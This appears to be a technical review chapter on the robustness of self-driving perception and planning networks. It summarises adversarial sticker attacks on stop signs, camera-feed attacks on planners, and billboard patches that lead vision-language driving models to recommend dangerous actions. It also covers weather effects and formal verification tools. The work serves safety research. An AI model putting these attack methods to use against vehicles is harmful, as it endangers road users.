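*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports similar results for further robust ImageNet classifiers, tested on 1,000 images. Their accuracy was about 70% to 79% on unaltered images and 38.8% to 53.6% under AutoAttack. After more than ten years of research, the typical robust ImageNet network still misclassifies about half of the images under changes of at most 4/255. The networks in these rankings classify whole pictures and do not drive cars, but there is little reason to expect a detector trained in the usual way, without protection, to do better.

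### Nearby errors and ordinary traffic

These results support the premise that passing a test on one input is little evidence about the inputs around it. If a detector finds the pedestrian in one image, a tester can't conclude that it will find the same pedestrian in every image that looks identical. For a normally trained network, this conclusion is almost always false, since the attacks found a wrong answer within 8/255 of nearly every CIFAR-10 test image.

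Random camera noise is very unlikely to produce such an input, because it has no tendency to line up with a network's weights. In the weighted-sum example, the odds are one in 10^3,700. A thousand cars that each record 20 images a second, day and night, collect about 630 billion images in a year, which is far too few to make such an accident likely. An attacker can line up the changes deliberately, which makes this a security problem, but natural failures need some other cause.

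A network's errors on inputs close to ones it handles correctly also do not weaken the statistical case for testing, because a random sample of real traffic contains such inputs only as often as they occur on the road. Someone who accepts a low measured risk can therefore agree with everything in the adversarial literature and still ask how often such inputs reach a camera.

Natural changes to an image can be more of a problem than the odds for random noise suggest, because many of them are not random in this sense. Ford and colleagues found an example by accident. One of their ImageNet networks classified 57% of heavily noisy images correctly, but only 10% when they used published files of the same kind of images, which differed only by ordinary JPEG compression. People can hardly see any difference between the two versions, and nobody had designed the compression to mislead a network.

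Making a network more robust to small changes does not guarantee that it will handle natural ones either. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on adversarial examples. It was more robust to small changes, noise and blur than its normally trained counterpart, but with the strongest change in contrast it was right only 55% of the time, compared with 85% for the normal network. It also did much worse in artificial fog.

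## What adversarial and natural changes do to driving systems

An attacker who edits a digital image can set every pixel value exactly. Someone who alters a real traffic sign has less control, because printers reproduce colours only roughly and the camera records the sign as distance, angle and light change. Most of a 4/255 change would disappear before it reached the network. Physical attacks therefore rely on visible changes that look harmless, such as stickers.

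### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained two networks to classify traffic signs. They then put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign to make the networks classify it as a speed limit sign. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. The first network gave the intended wrong answer from all 15 positions, and the second, tested with similar stickers, did so from 12.

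The researchers also drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filmed it with a smartphone and tested the networks on every tenth frame. The first network classified the sign as the speed limit sign in 84.8% of these frames, and the second did so in 87.5%. When the sign had no stickers, the first network recognised it as a stop sign in every frame.

The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers knew the parameters of both networks, tested angles steeper than 15 degrees only from 10 feet or closer, and cut the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped the pictures less exactly, the attack produced its intended answer less often, in 70% of cases for one network and 60% for the other, but the networks still got the sign wrong in 90% and 100% of cases respectively.

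Lu and colleagues disputed the practical importance of such results. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), they first argued that physical attacks rarely survive realistic changes of view. After the drive-by tests, their *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that standard detectors still found the stop sign with stickers on it. A detector has to find the sign in the whole street scene, while a classifier receives a picture of the sign alone. Eykholt and colleagues accepted that they had tested only classifiers, but reported that an improved version of their method had since fooled a detector too. Distance and angle therefore make an attack harder but do not reliably prevent it. These studies did not show how cars on sale would react.

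### Cars that remember a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a network. They had no access to the carmakers' software, so they calculated the patterns on two publicly available networks. They then drove each car at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park in sunshine.

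The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and network, three times each. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

One reason may be that many cars keep detected signs in memory. The researchers placed a sign in view of each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Judging by their dashboards, three of the four cars still acted on the sign. Such a car keeps a sign in memory until it has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it.

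Suppose that a car remembers any sign it detects and has 20 independent chances to detect one. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of hiding it throughout. When Wang and colleagues included this memory in their measure of success, the success rates of some attacks, reported as about 50% to 90%, fell to 6.6% or less. The memory has the opposite effect on a false sign. If the network has a 10% chance of reporting a sign that isn't there at each of the 20 opportunities, the chance that the car remembers it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

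Memory can't explain all the failed attacks. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop sign did have a memory. The carmakers' networks may differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to transfer. Three attempts per combination are also few, since an attack that works 60% of the time has a 6% chance of failing three times in a row. The study does show that an attack's success rate on a single network is a poor guide to its success on a complete product. But it measured what the dashboard displayed, and a driver who sees the sign will stop whatever the dashboard shows.

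### Networks that steer or choose a path

A steering network can be attacked without a traffic sign. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues trained two networks to choose between left, straight and right. They used recorded images from the Udacity competition, whose networks Tian and colleagues had tested. Changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.82 were enough to make one of the two networks choose any wrong direction the attacker wanted. Spread evenly over the 49,152 values of an image, a change of that size would change each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

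The other network required a norm of up to 121, which on the same scale is an average change of more than half the range from dark to bright. Chernikova and colleagues attribute the difference to that network's greater complexity.

They also attacked a network that predicts the steering angle. The attack multiplied the squared error by 69 in the worst case, but the median factor was only 2.4. In their example, the predicted angle changed from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. Whether a two-degree change matters depends on the car's speed, the bend and how long the error lasts. They did not test the effect in a moving car.

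Recent end-to-end planners can react more abruptly. Many of them score each path in a fixed set and choose the one with the highest score. Two paths with almost equal scores may lead to very different places, so a small shift in the scores can move the planned path by metres. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested four such planners by changing the front camera's image by at most 8/255. The planned paths led to a collision that was the car's fault in 25.8% to 50.7% of the scenarios, depending on the planner. The planners' overall scores for safe and comfortable driving fell by 39.8% to 80.1%.

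This attacker knows the planner's parameters and can alter the camera feed inside the car. Calculating each change also took one to two seconds, during which a moving car records many new images. The result is therefore better evidence that the planners are sensitive than that such an attack is likely. A single change calculated in advance would avoid the delay, and *UniAda* (2026) reports one that works on every image and affects both steering and acceleration. On three driving systems, it increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the closest earlier method.

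Vision-language models, which describe a scene in words and recommend an action, have similar weaknesses. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) reports simulator tests of three such models. In one scenario, a car approached a pedestrian on a crossing while an altered advertisement hung in a bus shelter. In another, a roadside billboard was meant to make a car on a motorway turn right into a concrete barrier.

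The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the altered advertisement, and inappropriate actions in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without it. As with stop signs, the attacks' success depended on distance. They worked best between 10 and 25 metres, where the car had to decide whether to brake, and failed beyond about 30 metres and very close up.

A correct description of the scene does not guarantee a safe action. With the altered advertisement in view, one model's output mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so by this count the output did both in at least 16.6% of frames. The true overlap may be smaller, because the researchers counted words such as "crossing" as mentions of the pedestrian.

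*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports wrong driving commands from several models, and from different viewpoints.

### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

Most of these experiments measure only the network's output or the planned path, so they don't show what the car would have done. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks hid objects from the detector more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system, which included tracking, planning and control. It also cites a case in which patterns on the road surface made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react.

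*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenPilot, a level 2 system with more than 10,000 users, in a simulator with an emergency brake and a simulated driver. Only some adversarial patterns both fool the network and cause unsafe driving, so the researchers inserted the resulting errors directly into the network's output instead of using the patterns.

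Their emergency brake calculates the time to collision by dividing the gap to the car ahead by the closing speed. At 50 mph, it brakes with 90% of full force once this time falls below 5.9 seconds. Behind a car doing 30 mph, that happens at a gap of about 53 metres. If the brake relies on the network, and the network overestimates the gap by 15 metres, braking starts at 38 metres instead. Slowing by 20 mph to match the car ahead uses only about 5 metres of the gap, so the cars don't collide. An overestimate of about 50 metres would leave too little room, which is why Chen and colleagues stress that the emergency brake needs its own sensor.

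Steering errors were harder to correct. The simulated driver normally took 2.5 seconds to react, and a car at 50 mph travels 56 metres in that time. Very alert drivers prevented noticeably more of these accidents.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine camera images with data from other sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The tests disturbed only the cameras, and the simulator carried out every steering and braking command. This setup examines a common reply to adversarial examples in driverless systems, that an attacker would have to fool several sensors at once. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle, 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian and 0.7 for each red light run. Without disturbance, Transfuser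 scored 100 and Interfuser 74.

| Change to the camera images | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, at most 4 brightness steps | 23 | 1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Coloured stripes, high severity | 0.3 | 100 | 22 | 60 | 13 | 100 |

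Undisturbed lidar did not protect these systems from strong blur. An attacker may be able to fool a combined system by disturbing only the sensor it relies on most. Researchers have also attacked lidar successfully, according to Yan and Yin.

The other results are erratic. Transfuser drove perfectly with stripes in every fourth frame but not with stripes in only every eleventh, and Interfuser sometimes did better with stripes than without. All the figures come from a single 1,130-metre route, on which a single collision changes the score drastically. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses under attack to its additional safety controller, but that controller also made it so cautious that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route.

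A test that measures collisions may still miss how a system behaves when it drives. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path, but the recorded traffic continues as before. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the path and produces the next image from its new position. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a planner called DiffusionDrive on additional dangerous scenes from another method. The planner then had its lowest collision rate in an open-loop test, but in closed-loop driving it collided in 38.8% of cases, slightly more than the 37.5% before the extra training. The planned-path results of Bouzidi and colleagues therefore need to be confirmed in closed-loop tests before anyone treats them as crash rates.

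### Weather, light and dirt

Natural changes usually alter pixel values much more than adversarial ones do. If the whole image brightens by a tenth of the brightness range, every pixel value rises by about 25 of 255 steps. That is more than six times the usual limit of 4/255 for adversarial changes on ImageNet, although a person still sees the same street. A network can therefore be robust to every change within that limit and still fail when sunlight brightens the scene.

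Fog shows how the weather changes an image. Light from an object fades on its way to the camera, and the fog adds its own brightness. A simple model of a pixel value is

x′ = t · x + (1 − t) · a

where x is the value in clear air, a is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that arrives. With a visibility of 100 metres, t is about 22% at a distance of 50 metres. A pedestrian who differs from the background by 0.1 in clear air then differs by only 0.022, or about six brightness steps. A person may still see the outline. If the network no longer does, the fault lies in the network's sensitivity to contrast.

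Glare can destroy the information a network needs. When a low sun drives the pixels to their maximum value, a pale coat and the bright road behind it are recorded as the same value, and no network can recover the difference. The car then needs another sensor or has to slow down. Retraining may help when contrast is low, but it can't restore information the camera didn't record, so engineers have to distinguish the two cases.

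Dirt on the lens covers the same part of the image in every frame, so waiting for the next frame doesn't help, whereas it does when a windscreen wiper hides a pedestrian for an instant. Unusual poses can cause failures even when the image is perfectly clear. If nearly all the people in the training data are standing or walking, a network may miss someone who has fallen off a bicycle. In this case there is no small change to undo, and a limit on changes to pixels doesn't cover it.

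*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measured the effect of artificial snow on two end-to-end planners, ST-P3 and UniAD. ST-P3's planned path led to a collision in 6.58% of cases on average and was 11.7 metres from the reference path after three seconds. For UniAD, the figures were 0.97% and 2.0 metres. Letting the systems adapt to the snow while driving lowered the collision rates to 3.43% for ST-P3 and 0.84% for UniAD.

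The study describes these improvements as 63.4% and 19.1%. If these are shares of the increase in collision rate caused by the snow, the rates without snow must have been about 1.6% for ST-P3 and 0.3% for UniAD, and snow multiplied them by roughly four and three. The deliberate attacks of Bouzidi and colleagues led to far higher collision rates, though on other planners and in a different test. But a snowstorm affects every car in a city at once, whereas an attacker has to reach each car or sign.

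This snow is artificial, like Tian and colleagues' fog, so the figures may be too high or too low. Real snow also covers lane markings, sticks to sensors and changes how people drive.

Driving systems can fail in unusual situations even when no one has altered the image to deceive them. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes* also put two planners through simulated near-collisions with other road users in closed-loop driving. SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of these scenes and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%. Training on dangerous scenes chosen to expose each planner's weaknesses reduced these rates to 12.2% and 19.2%. The scenes were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues found that even on a dry road on a bright morning, without any attack, OpenPilot sometimes braked hard only when it was already very close to the car ahead.

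### Flicker between frames

Even when the scene hardly changes, a detector can find a pedestrian in one frame and miss the same pedestrian in the next. How much this matters depends on how the misses are distributed. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrian images. The first misses them at random, so the chance of missing a given pedestrian in all of ten consecutive frames is one in ten billion. The second recognises nine pedestrians out of ten in every frame and never detects the tenth. Both score the same on single images, but only the second regularly leaves a pedestrian off the object list.

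Real errors lie between these extremes, because consecutive images resemble each other and dirt or an unusual coat stays the same. This weakens the objection that an attacker would have to fool many frames. The attacks by Fernandez and colleagues lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, or three to four seconds at two frames per second. Software that waits for three to five frames to agree would have accepted the wrong answer.

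Random misses also cause delays. Suppose the tracking software adds an object to the list only after three detections in a row, so that the car doesn't brake for every false alarm. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 90% of frames, getting three in a row takes 3.7 frames on average. At 50%, it takes 14. At 20 frames a second, 14 frames last 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

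In tests by Sahu and colleagues, occasional bad frames were enough to disrupt the manoeuvre. With blur in every eleventh frame, or about twice a second, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 36, which corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles. With blur in every fourth frame, the score fell to 18, yet the car stayed closer to the centre of its lane than it had without any blur, so a test that measured only lane position would have missed the problem.

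Memory can bridge such gaps, as it does for traffic signs, but pedestrians move. A car that relies on an old position for too long may brake for someone who has left the road, or plan a path through a pedestrian's current position.

### A sign of brittleness

Safety engineers have reason to study adversarial examples even if they expect no attacker, because light, weather or sensor noise may expose the same weaknesses. Yan and Yin discuss adversarial examples in connection with SOTIF, and their list of attack methods includes ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and artificial weather. Producing such changes requires no knowledge of the network, and many of them resemble what a camera encounters on the road.

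An adversarial search can also find in seconds a weakness that a test fleet might not encounter for years. But some errors occur only with a precisely calculated change that weather would never produce, so engineers who find an adversarial example have to check whether natural changes can cause the same error. For the stop sign, they could test the network on photographs of signs with ordinary graffiti and old stickers.

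Sceptics also argue that nobody has shown such an attack to have caused a real crash. None of the experiments described here did, since they took place in simulators, on recordings or under controlled conditions. Someone who wants to cause an accident also has simpler means, such as removing a stop sign. These are good reasons to consider deliberate attacks a minor danger at present, although investigators could easily mistake an adversarial sticker for graffiti. These reasons don't apply to natural triggers. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones several times, and the company's explanation to NHTSA involved no attacker.

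## Proving properties of the network itself

A test shows a network's output for one image, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite. Verification software calculates limits that the outputs for the whole set cannot exceed, then checks whether the property holds everywhere within those limits. It does this without running the network on each input.

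### Intervals in place of numbers

A network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output is enough to show how this works:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

Suppose a positive y means "pedestrian". For x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, both neurons output 0.5 and y is 0.5, so the network correctly detects a pedestrian. The property to prove is that y stays positive when each input changes by at most ε.

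Interval bound propagation replaces every number with a range. If ε is 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is then 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The other ranges follow in the same way:

| Quantity | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
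| h₁ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| y | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 1.3 |

For changes up to 0.1, y is at least 0.1, so a few subtractions are enough to prove the property for infinitely many inputs. For a full layer with weights W and offsets b, the software stores the midpoint c and the half-width r of each range. The new midpoints are Wc + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

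For changes up to 0.2, the range of y includes negative values and the proof fails, although the property is true. Both neurons stay switched on throughout this region, so the network computes

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5 = 1.5 − 2x₂

and the true range is 0.1 to 0.9. The lower limit of −0.3 combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. The smallest h₁ requires x₁ to be 0.8 and the largest h₂ requires it to be 1.2, which cannot both be the case. Interval arithmetic forgets that the two neurons share an input.

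The method is therefore sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved, because its ranges always contain every output the network can produce. But the ranges are loose, meaning they may also contain outputs the network cannot produce. In this example the property holds for all changes below 0.25, but intervals can prove it only below 0.125. Looseness builds up from layer to layer. If each of ten layers unnecessarily doubled the width of the range, the final range would be about a thousand times too wide.

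### Splitting into cases

An exact method must track which neurons are on. In the example, both neurons are on for all changes up to 0.25, so the network is a single linear function whose minimum is easy to find. For changes up to 0.3, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 can each range from −0.1 to 1.1, so there are four on-off combinations, each with its own linear function. A solver can rule out the combination with both neurons off, which would need an x₁ below 0.5. With both on, it finds x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.8, where y is −0.1. This is a counterexample, an actual input for which the network gives the wrong answer.

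One way to describe such cases to a general-purpose solver is a mixed-integer linear program. If z is a neuron's weighted sum, with known limits l below zero and u above it, these constraints force h to equal max(0, z):

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1

If a is 0, the constraints force h = 0, and if a is 1, they force h = z. The solver tries values for the a's and discards whole groups of combinations as soon as it can show that none of them violates the property.

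Reluplex, published in 2017, instead extended the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear problems. It lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. Its test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, and one of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

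Every known exact method still takes exponential time in the worst case. One of the competition's benchmarks turns logical puzzles known as 3-SAT into networks with a single hidden layer, so that the puzzle has a solution exactly when the network violates the property. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method does. Typical cases can be easier, and four tools solved all 100 of the benchmark's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

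### Bounding first, branching where necessary

The most successful tools combine bounds that are quick to compute with selective splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, starts with linear bounds, which are upper and lower limits on each neuron written as formulas in the inputs instead of a fixed range. In the small network with changes up to 0.2, x₁ still cancels out in these formulas, so the tool gets the exact range at once.

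A neuron that may be on or off has a bend in its response, which the tool encloses between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l),  with α between 0 and 1

For l = −0.1 and u = 1.1, the upper line is at most about 0.09 too high. Every α in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so the tool can adjust the α's of all neurons by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. If the property is still unproved, the tool picks an undecided neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The β's in the tool's name are adjustable numbers that account for these added conditions. The tool then calculates new bounds for both subproblems and keeps splitting only those it hasn't yet proved.

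Tools can also split the inputs. Dividing the x₁ range of 0.8 to 1.2 into five equal pieces completes the failed proof, since plain intervals then show that y is at least 0.02 in each piece. Splitting inputs works well with two inputs or with the five of ACAS Xu. With 150,528 pixel values, cutting each range once would create 2^150,528 pieces, so for images the tools mostly split neurons.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in the 2026 competition, shows how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and calculates optimised linear bounds, but never branches. It produced 544 proofs in the regular part of the competition, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

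### What the tools could prove in 2026

The regular part of the competition had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 93.8%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. But almost a third of the problems came from one benchmark with sentence classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved every problem in that benchmark. It solved 90.9% of the other problems.

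Its results varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | What may change | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | Five values describing the flight situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Every pixel value | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Every pixel value | 139 | 38 | 23 |
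| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From a single pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel value, by up to 1 to 15 brightness steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These shares don't measure the proportion of images a verifier can handle, because the organisers and participants choose the problems. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, for instance, the proposers left out images that a basic method could already verify. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, the largest network in the table, but some of those problems allow only one pixel to change. The amount of splitting depends mainly on how many neurons the permitted changes can switch on or off.

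In 2018, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* proposed making verification practical for modern networks by tailoring algorithms to them and by designing networks that are easier to verify. The competition results show large progress on the algorithms. Verifying a network with a few million parameters and small input images is now feasible, but driving networks receive much larger images.

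A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe PyRAT's bounds as sound and its method as complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches a yes or no given enough time. These claims are about the method, and the code may still contain bugs. The competition's organisers therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong result and give only 10 for a right one. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN was among the eight, with one such answer.

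The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known beforehand. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. The proposers had already removed nearly all images with an easily found counterexample, so nobody could refute the extra 77 results. ACT may have found better bounds, but it also gave ten wrong or unusable answers on other benchmarks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such answers, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it matter less who or what wrote the verifier.

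Rounding causes a subtler problem, since many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with rounded numbers. The competition's adaptive cruise control benchmark had 50 problems, of which α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17, so each must have found a counterexample to at least one property that α,β-CROWN had "proved". Neither side lost points, probably because a rule accepts counterexamples whose outputs miss the required limit by up to 0.0001. A developer can avoid such disputes by proving a slightly stricter property than the car needs.

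### Training a network so that a proof succeeds

Networks trained in the usual way are hard to verify and mostly not robust anyway, so researchers build the worst permitted change into the training:

minimise over θ:  (1/N) · Σᵢ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( f(xᵢ + d; θ), yᵢ )

The inner maximum takes too much computation to find exactly, so adversarial training replaces it with the loss for the worst change an attack can find in a few steps. Another change may be worse, so this value is only a lower limit on the maximum, and adversarial training gives no guarantee about the finished network. Certified training uses an upper limit, typically from interval bounds. If the upper limit is small, no permitted change can make the loss large.

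However, certified training also penalises networks that are robust but have loose bounds, such as the two-neuron network. A network that computed 1.5 − 2x₂ directly would give the same answers for changes up to 0.2, and its interval bounds would be exact. Certified training pushes the parameters towards such forms, which leaves the network less freedom to fit the data. Newer methods such as MTL-IBP therefore train on a weighted mixture of the attack's loss and the interval bound.

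Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six image classifiers, which he considers state of the art, and contributed them to the 2026 competition as a benchmark. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the answer:

| Dataset and largest change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
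| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy than the ordinary CNN-7 but may be more robust. If all the undecided images are counted as robust, its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the CNN-7. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, and those images alone took about 35 days of computing.

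In the public ranking, where networks only have to withstand known attacks, the best CIFAR-10 network reaches about 75% accuracy at 8/255, compared with a certified 35.5% here. Part of the difference is because Kaulen's networks are comparatively small. The gap may also narrow if someone finds a stronger attack, since that could lower the 75% but not the certified accuracy.

Adversarial training also reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, as Bunzel's comparison showed. A car may then make more mistakes in everyday traffic in exchange for protection against changes that rarely occur there. No proof would make a pedestrian detector useful if it was right only 57% of the time, like the certified CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

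### Adding noise on purpose

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers. For an image x, a program creates many copies with random noise, runs the network f on each, and returns the most frequent answer:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + δ) = c is most probable

The noise δ has standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The guarantee applies to this new classifier g, not to f. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight version of it. If p_A is the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up, no change with an L2 norm below

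R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the answer. Without a separate estimate for the runner-up, one can assume that p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Ford and colleagues used this formula for ordinary networks, with 1 − p_A as the error rate under noise. They had to assume a flat boundary, but for the smoothed classifier the formula holds for any shape, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Of all boundaries with the same error rate, a flat one makes errors increase fastest as the image moves towards it.

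Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network classifies 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as "pedestrian". The true p_A is then at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, R would be only 0.95, because a finite sample can't show that p_A is exactly 1. If p_A might be below one half, the procedure returns no label. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes this rule and extends the method from classifying whole images to labelling individual pixels, which driving systems do to find free road.

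A radius of 0.57 is small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, because a change of that size, spread evenly, alters each value by less than half a brightness step. Covering every change of one full step per value requires a radius of 1.52. At the same level of agreement, σ would then have to be about 0.66, or 169 of 255 brightness steps. Hardly any network could recognise a distant pedestrian in such noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several works that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

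Smoothing's great advantage is that it works with any network, however large. It produced the first certificates for ImageNet classifiers, which other methods couldn't handle at the time. Its main weakness is speed, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). With 100,000 copies per image, a camera recording 20 images a second would require two million network runs a second. The certificates are also statistical, so at 99.9% confidence, up to 72 of the 72,000 issued in an hour could be wrong on average. Using fewer copies saves time but reduces either the radius or the confidence.

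### Proofs for driving functions

The motion predictor of Cheng and colleagues is an early example from driving. It takes 84 numbers, including the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the state of the road, and computes a probability distribution over sideways speeds and accelerations. The summary of their paper describes a guarantee for moves to the right, but their published results concern the equivalent requirement for moves to the left, that the mean suggested speed to the left must stay below a limit when there is a vehicle on the left.

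They translated each network into a mixed-integer linear program and calculated the highest value that this mean speed could reach:

| Network (layers × neurons) | Highest sideways speed with a vehicle on the left | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
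| 4 × 60 | Proved never above 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

For the largest network, the solver could not find the maximum in time, but it could prove that the maximum was no more than 3 m/s. Although the networks had the same training data, not all of them met the safety requirement, which surprised Cheng and colleagues. The proof gives engineers a number they can use to choose between networks.

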